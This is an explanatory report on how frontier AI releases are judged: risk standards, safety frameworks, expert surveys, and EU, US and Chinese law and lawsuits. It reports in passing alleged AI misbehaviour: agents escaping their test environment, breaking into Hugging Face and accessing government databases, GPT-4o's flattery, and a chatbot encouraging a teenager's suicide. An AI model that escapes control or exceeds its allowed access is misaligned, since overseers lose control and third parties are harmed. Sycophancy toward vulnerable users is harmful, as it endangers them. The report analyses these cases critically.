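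| Conditions for experiments on society | Learn what you can beforehand, start small, stay able to stop, get public approval | No rule for weighing one condition against another | Only partly acceptable |
| Safety case | Release only after a documented argument for safety has passed review | The author usually wants to go ahead | Not yet |

### Benefits, harms and added risk

The practice of weighing benefits against harms owes much to Jeremy Bentham and other utilitarians, who judged an action by its effect on everyone's welfare. Governments use a version of it to decide on dams, vaccines and safety rules. For each option, they multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products, then choose the option with the highest total.

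OpenAI had some evidence of benefits. In a blind comparison of replies to 5,214 prompts, people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in 70.2% of cases. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher on the company's tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI described many dangers but gave no probabilities for them.

An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose GPT-4 would save a million people an hour a week, and an hour is worth $20. Delaying release another six months would cost about $520 million. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by slightly more than half a percentage point. If the chance was already smaller than that, the risk of such a disaster could not justify the delay. The early tests suggested a small chance, so this standard probably favoured release, but nobody had a figure for that chance. The method also lets large gains for users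 outweigh harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

Marginal risk is easier to estimate. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it for open-weight models as the extra risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. An analyst has to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk the model adds, consider how easily people could defend themselves against that added risk, and state any assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked had left out part of this analysis.

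The added risk can differ a lot between kinds of misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, a judgement that no longer holds for the models of 2026. They did find a considerable added risk of fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can train an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on an ordinary laptop.

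The same method works for a hosted model like GPT-4. OpenAI's testers found it no better than existing tools at breaking into computer systems, and worse at finding new flaws. It saved time in research on weapons, but an attacker would still have needed hard-to-get materials and laboratory equipment. The testers thought it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, but on balance the added risk looked modest.

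The added risk looks even smaller when 14 March is compared with the day before, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already been running on GPT-4 for five weeks. But Microsoft, which created that baseline, was OpenAI's partner, and small risks from successive companies can add up to a large one. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework is not a complete rule for release decisions. It does not weigh benefits, consider the downsides of withholding a model, or cover risks nobody has thought of.

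### Precaution

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. In 1998 a group of scientists and campaigners proposed a stronger version of this principle, in which whoever wants to go ahead with a risky activity must bear the burden of proof.

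The Rio version of the precautionary principle fits GPT-4 well. The most serious uncertainty was whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, which ARC had not been able to judge reliably. Letting ARC train and test the final model might have added a few weeks to six months of safety work. OpenAI could reply that ARC's early results were reassuring and that it could switch the model off. Those are good reasons to expect no disaster, but they only weakly justify skipping such a short test. The stronger version of the principle would have ruled out releasing GPT-4, and probably every frontier model since.

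The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because a ban also has dangers. For example, people may die if better medical advice arrives later. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) worries that precaution relies on scenarios people can imagine, which may not be the ones that matter. He argues that the unlikely prospect of tiny self-copying robots consuming the planet drew attention away from more important problems with nanotechnology. Something similar may have happened with chatbots, since OpenAI had ARC test GPT-4 for self-copying more than two years before it made emotional reliance a standard test.

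### Conditions for experimenting on society

Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a new technology but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, as a deliberate experiment, and watching what happens.

He adapts the rules for medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, into sixteen conditions. He does not require individual consent, because it would give everyone affected a veto and because nobody can properly consent to unknown risks. The table applies the conditions most relevant to GPT-4.

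| Condition | GPT-4 in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Not met: ARC had not tested the final model |
| Monitoring, and the ability to change or stop the experiment | Largely met, because OpenAI hosted the model |
| Gradual scaling up | Partly met: subscribers and developers on a waiting list came first |
| A reasonable expectation of social benefits | Met |
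| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Not met |
| The people involved can withdraw | Met for most users, not for the victims of misuse |
| Harm is reversible, or people receive compensation | Mostly not met: OpenAI's terms capped what it would owe a user at a year's fees or $100, whichever was more |

Governments share the blame for OpenAI's failure to get approval from a public body, because no such body existed. The first failure in the table is more clearly the company's own. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the same framework to technology at work, where the right to withdraw is a particular problem because an employee whose manager adopts GPT-4 may have to change jobs to leave the experiment.

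Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, so a release may be acceptable even if it fails some of them. This makes the framework flexible, but two people can agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether the release is acceptable.

### A documented argument for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and extended the practice to offshore oil platforms after 167 people died on Piper Alpha in 1988. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that a safety case for an AI model might use: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards prevent it from doing harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

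*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers start drafting a safety case when they plan a new training run, promise not to deploy future systems until the case has passed an internal review, and share the case with governments. Early versions could simply spell out arguments that existing system cards leave implicit.

OpenAI came fairly close to this with GPT-4. It could have used ARC's results to argue that the model was unable to spread by itself, but a reviewer would have noticed the gap in ARC's testing at once. OpenAI called the launch "a balance between minimizing risk from deployment, enabling positive use cases" and learning. It identified the right considerations but didn't argue that the balance was right.

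Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a plane with 30 years of successful flying was safe. AI companies may be tempted to assume that a new model is safe because earlier models caused no disaster.

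Most of the disagreement over GPT-4 is about missing evidence. A company that weighs costs and benefits or estimates marginal risk can act on its best guess, but under a precautionary or safety-case standard, a serious gap in the evidence is a reason to wait. Giving ARC a few more weeks to test the model would therefore have brought the verdicts much closer together, though it would not have provided the public approval that van de Poel wants.

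### When a reckless release turns out well

None of these standards depends on what happened after the launch. In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases in which we judge people partly by things they could not control. Suppose two companies skip the same safety test. One company's model has a fault that kills someone, and the other's does not. The public will probably blame only the first company, though both took the same risk. Some philosophers think the unlucky company does deserve more blame, and courts often punish harm more severely than a near miss. But someone deciding whether to allow the next release has to judge the decision itself.

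A good outcome is only weak evidence that a release decision was sound. Suppose a reckless release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 1% chance, and that we initially think a company is equally likely to have been reckless or careful. A disaster raises the probability that it was reckless from 50% to 91%. If nothing happens, the probability falls only to 48%. Ten releases in a row without a disaster would lower it to about 28%, so a long record is some evidence of care, but the absence of a catastrophe from GPT-4 is almost no evidence that OpenAI decided well.

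Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of what was predictable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told how it ended judged that ending to have been more likely than the others did. This hindsight bias can make judgments of companies unfair. The testers' remark that the flattering GPT-4o update felt slightly off now seems an obvious warning, but testers may say the same about many harmless updates. It is fairer to criticize OpenAI for having no test for a risk it knew about.

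### From standards to thresholds

Companies can protect themselves from both biases by deciding in advance what would stop a release. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the results with them. Safety frameworks apply this idea to AI, and a company that lacks the required safeguards is supposed to hold the model back.

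OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one standard for release. The company rated the model's risk in hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and took the highest rating as the overall one. If a model passed the "high" threshold, OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards had lowered its rating to "medium". GPT-4o was rated borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so the rule did not prevent its release.

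This is a precautionary rule, because the company must stop before any harm occurs. Frameworks also include parts of the other standards. OpenAI and Meta use marginal risk to choose which dangers to track, counting only those that are "net new". Some companies promise something like a safety case for their most capable models. But a company cannot give itself the public approval that van de Poel requires.

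Ideally a company would first state how much risk it will accept, such as a maximum probability of a certain number of deaths, and then choose thresholds that keep the risk below this level. Otherwise outsiders can see the thresholds but can't tell whether they are right.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on how well they do this, using 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

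| Area | Median score | Score for a company that adopted every rival's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that a typical company could have tripled its score by copying rules its competitors had already adopted, which answers the objection that the benchmark is unrealistic. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and almost none had a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

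The scores measure what companies promised in writing, not what they did. xAI, for instance, launched Grok 4 without sharing the test results it had committed to share. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, but xAI dropped them from the final version a month after launch. The rankings also depend on judgement. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, while a broader assessment by AI Lab Watch put it far behind. Stelling and colleagues work for or with SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Their score for Anthropic applies to a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

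### What experts wanted companies to do

Six weeks after GPT-4's launch, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues began asking experts what leading AI developers should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 people and got 51 replies, about half from people who worked at such companies. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

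Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before deployment, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, use red teams and restrict how people may use the model. OpenAI had done most of this for GPT-4, at least in part. Support was weaker for measures that would have constrained the launch more.

| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
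| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 |
| Outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pausing development if tests find dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Staged deployment | 1.3 |
| Access for independent researchers to deployed models | 1.2 |
| Treating internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Not deploying models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |

The survey is good evidence that a consensus on testing already existed in spring 2023, at least among specialists, but it is weaker evidence about what a company should do with the results. Someone can support an audit without thinking the company must wait for it to finish, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that wording the survey in abstract terms increased agreement. They also chose whom to invite, and probably favoured experts they already knew.

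Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk. The experts came from a wider range of fields than those in the 2023 survey, including critical infrastructure, democracy and discrimination, and only 8% worked in industry. Depending on the risk, 70 to 86% thought assessments before deployment would be effective, and 62 to 87% said the same of outside audits. These figures are lower than those from 2023, but the question was harder to answer yes to, because a company may have a duty to try something that does not work very well. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, which was not true of most releases at the time.

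### Who should have to prove their case?

The evidence about a model's risks is usually inconclusive before its release, so the decision goes against whoever has the burden of proof. If developers have it, they must withhold the model until they can show that it is safe enough, whereas if critics have it, developers may release the model unless someone shows that it is too dangerous.

The main argument for putting the burden on developers is practical, because they have the model, its training records and the money for tests, and they profit from the release. ARC could not have closed the gap in its GPT-4 results without OpenAI's help. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) add a reason based on who gets hurt. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged users and the public most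 vulnerable, but gave developers and public authorities the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, because those who could reduce a danger are not the ones who would suffer most from it.

There is also a respectable case for putting the burden of proof on critics. People in free societies can normally sell or publish something without first proving it harmless, and nobody can prove that a model has no rare faults. Requiring strong proof of safety would delay useful products and favour rich companies that can afford years of tests. Opponents could also block almost any release by thinking of new dangers. The harms feared from GPT-2, for example, were hard to find after its release. But critics can rarely study a model before its release.

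A regulator could decide instead, after hearing from both sides. That would give the decision more public legitimacy and stop the company from judging its own case. But officials would still need a rule for deciding when the evidence is inconclusive. They may also be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for benefits they delayed.

The burden does not have to be equally heavy for every model. Suppose a model brings a benefit *b* if it is harmless and causes harm *h* if it is not, and the probability that it is harmful is *p*. Releasing it is better than never releasing it when (1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*, which means that

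*p* < *b*/(*b* + *h*).

In the earlier example about the value of waiting, where the benefit was 10 and the harm 200, a developer would have to be at least 95% sure that the model was harmless before releasing it. If a recall could limit the harm to 20, being 67% sure would be enough. So it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for open weights, or for a model that is very good at hacking, than for a small update to a hosted chatbot.

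The formula does not settle who must supply the evidence, but for a frontier model the developer is better placed to do so, because nobody else can do the research in time. The case for putting the burden on critics is stronger once outsiders have had access to a model for some months. By then they can test their fears, and a developer that wants to release a similar model can reasonably ask what they found.

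## What do laws and courts require before a release?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires official approval or a study by academics before a company releases a general-purpose language model. The EU has the strictest rules, which require companies to test their most capable models and reduce the risks. California makes companies publish their safety rules and a summary of their tests, and New York will too from January 2027. Courts can make a company pay for the harm a careless release causes, but they have only begun to consider how much testing a chatbot needs.

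| Rule | What the company must do before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models and reduce serious risks | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Judge the risks acceptable, usually get outside tests, write a report | The AI Office | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply | Yes, for companies that signed |
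| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report by launch day | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, and register with the state | A state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Have a safety team and an outside auditor | The auditor | None | Voluntary, with deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
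| US medicines law, for comparison | Prove that the drug is safe and works, and get approval | The Food and Drug Administration | Seizure, fines and prison | Yes |

### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The main duties, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, are to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole EU.

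The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed answer, but following it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. According to the law firm activeMind.legal, a company that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

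A company that follows the code first lists the serious risks its model might pose. The list must include large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The company then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the results with limits it has set in advance, leaving a safety margin. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and keep the model off the market if necessary. It must also write a report for the AI Office that justifies its decision and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test.

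This is close to a safety case, and CSET judged that it goes "far beyond current industry practices". But the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sends the report to the AI Office and does not need the office to approve it before the launch.

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that companies still give evaluators much less than the suggested time. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, because the code gives the 20 days as an example, not a fixed minimum, and other outsiders tested Astra too.

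Academics benefit mainly after release, when signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not sue or block evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Shayne Longpre and his colleagues had proposed a similar safe harbour for researchers in 2024.

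The European Commission got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. How far this power extends is less clear, because the Act excludes models that, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

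The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU AI Act lets the AI Office use independent experts (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*), so academics could do some of the work. The office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

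The office also depends on companies to report what happens inside them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) adds that Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

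### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer that trains a strong model more efficiently can stay below California's limit. Most duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed, the results, and how much outsiders were involved.

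xAI's six-week delay in publishing a report on Grok 4 would probably break this rule today, if the model was above the threshold. But a company that used no outside testers can simply report that it used none.

New York's lawmakers used California's SB 53 as the framework for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, according to JD Supra. The two laws have the same thresholds and nearly the same reporting duties, but New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A large developer must register before releasing a model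 in New York, but registering involves supplying contact details, a list of owners and a fee, not testing the model.

Both states define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an attack or serious crime that the model carries out largely by itself, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Neither law would have required OpenAI to test GPT-4o for flattery or study what chatbots do to people in distress.

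These laws may be most useful for turning a company's published promises into legal duties. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a reason within 30 days. Under either law, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its commitments to pause. The fines are small. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

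New York nearly had a rule that could block a release. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* adds that developers would have had to write a safety protocol before deploying a model. In 2026, before that version took effect, the legislature replaced it with one that did not include the ban.

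Two New York lawmakers want to restore some of that power. Their bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, would have state-licensed examiners check companies' risk assessments and let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state. A state office could also limit the computing power companies use for training. The bill is still a proposal; StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the lawmakers introduced it at the end of October.

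### The US federal government

Federal rules depend on companies' cooperation. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to give the government safety test results for their largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, although a company that wants federal contracts and goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse.

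On 29 September 2026, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write, but there are no comparable rules for auditing AI yet. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the auditing standards arrive. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without finding out whether its next model is dangerous. The government cannot fine a company just for breaking the accord, though it might be able to act if the company misled its customers.

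### Carelessness and defective products

Even without special rules for AI, people can sue a company that harms them. In a negligence case, they must show that the company owed them a duty to take care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused their injury.

An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a test for reasonable care in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man responsible for it was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

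*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose testing a chatbot update for flattery costs $20,000, and an untested update has a 5% chance of causing $2 million in harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so a company that skips the test is negligent. Even if the test would catch the fault only half the time, it would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, which is more than it costs.

The formula is much harder to apply to a rare disaster. Suppose that a month of extra research costs $10 million and would prevent a $2 billion accident if one were coming. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 20, the research saves $100 million on average, ten times its cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves only $200,000, a fiftieth of its cost. Experts can disagree by this much about a new model, and each would reach a confident verdict with the same formula. Judges and juries seldom use actual numbers anyway, and because they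 know that the harm happened, they are prone to hindsight bias.

A company can be liable for a danger it never looked for. In 1973 a federal appeals court held in an asbestos case that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and has a duty to test it. This is the closest American law comes to the critics' demand for research before release. A company also cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors test equally little. In a 1932 case about tugs that lost their cargo in a storm, Judge Learned Hand found the tugs' owners at fault for not providing working radios, though few other owners provided them at the time. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

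Product liability law gives injured people another way to sue. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect hurt them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective because of its design or because the manufacturer failed to warn about a danger. In some California cases, once a person shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. So the burden of proof can fall on the developer, but only after someone has been hurt.

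The law is still unsettled on whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead, but the company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final ruling. A new EU directive removes this doubt by treating software, including AI, as a product if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The company's own ignorance is not a defence, so avoiding research does not protect a developer from liability.

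A company cannot pay for damage far greater than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that large.

### The wrongful-death suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical help. Their claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices.

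The parents also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024 to beat an announcement by Google, and that this cut OpenAI's planned safety testing from months to a week. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they added that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide in the period before their son's death.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid users from seeking help to harm themselves and require under-18s to have a parent's permission. It also said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

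The allegation about the single week is less useful to the family than it sounds, because the rushed tests were for catastrophic risks. More weeks of the same tests would not necessarily have revealed how the model responds to a suicidal teenager over several months. The family has a stronger argument if it can show that OpenAI needed a different test. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that testers could have looked for before the launch. A court would still have to decide whether fixing that weakness would have saved their son.

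Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. These plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings about its flattery. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a later case, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

Families were still bringing new cases in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three negligence suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). These later suits may not concern GPT-4o or the speed of its launch. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling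 Up at OpenAI* that eight states sued OpenAI separately the same week, in complaints that share long passages and resemble earlier claims against Meta.

Raine v. OpenAI does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. If it ends in a settlement, as the Character.AI case did, the family may receive compensation without any court deciding whether a week of testing was enough.

### California's suit against OpenAI

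On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit is mainly about how OpenAI tested experimental models inside the company, not about the release of a model to the public. No court has ruled on the truth of the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, yet tested them with safeguards removed in an environment they could escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

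The complaint describes other incidents, including unauthorised access to a foreign government's health databases. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, since it could include harmless escapes and serious attacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

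California makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which state law defines as something that harms or obstructs a considerable number of people at once. A court can order whoever is responsible for a nuisance to end it. Local governments in California used this kind of claim against lead paint manufacturers, who settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought legislators should deal with such problems. OpenAI has taken steps to prevent another break-in and could argue that a single one is not a continuing nuisance. Bonta argues that the danger continues because OpenAI is still testing.

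The second claim is unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. This claim may be easier to prove, because a court can compare the company's statements with its records. The law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends largely on how many violations the court counts.

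ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the suit on the day it was filed and included no response from the company. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal defence may not come until mid-December or later. Bonta's complaint states that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it, but OpenAI had earlier said that its own security staff had also noticed unusual activity. OpenAI's argument that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack helps defend its releases, but not its tests.

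If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might delay some releases. Such an order would be stricter than anything in SB 53, but it would apply only to OpenAI.

### How medicines differ

American medicines once reached the public much as language models do now. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic without testing whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. No law had required a test. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 it also required them to show that the drug worked.

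A company must now get permission to begin testing a drug on people, and an ethics board has to approve each trial. The company then submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration, whose specialists usually take most of a year to review them. The company cannot sell the drug if the evidence is inconclusive, whereas an AI company can usually release its model in that situation. American law only requires the AI company to publish a summary of what it found.

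China comes closer than the EU or the United States to requiring official approval before a release. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public there have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But the assessment focuses mostly on illegal and politically forbidden content, so approval is weak evidence that a model is safe in other ways.

A licence for language models would delay useful products, and it would be hard to design because a chatbot has no single purpose for a regulator to approve. A regulator could more easily require approval for a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, for which good tests already exist. Setting a pass mark for a chatbot's effect on loneliness would be much harder.
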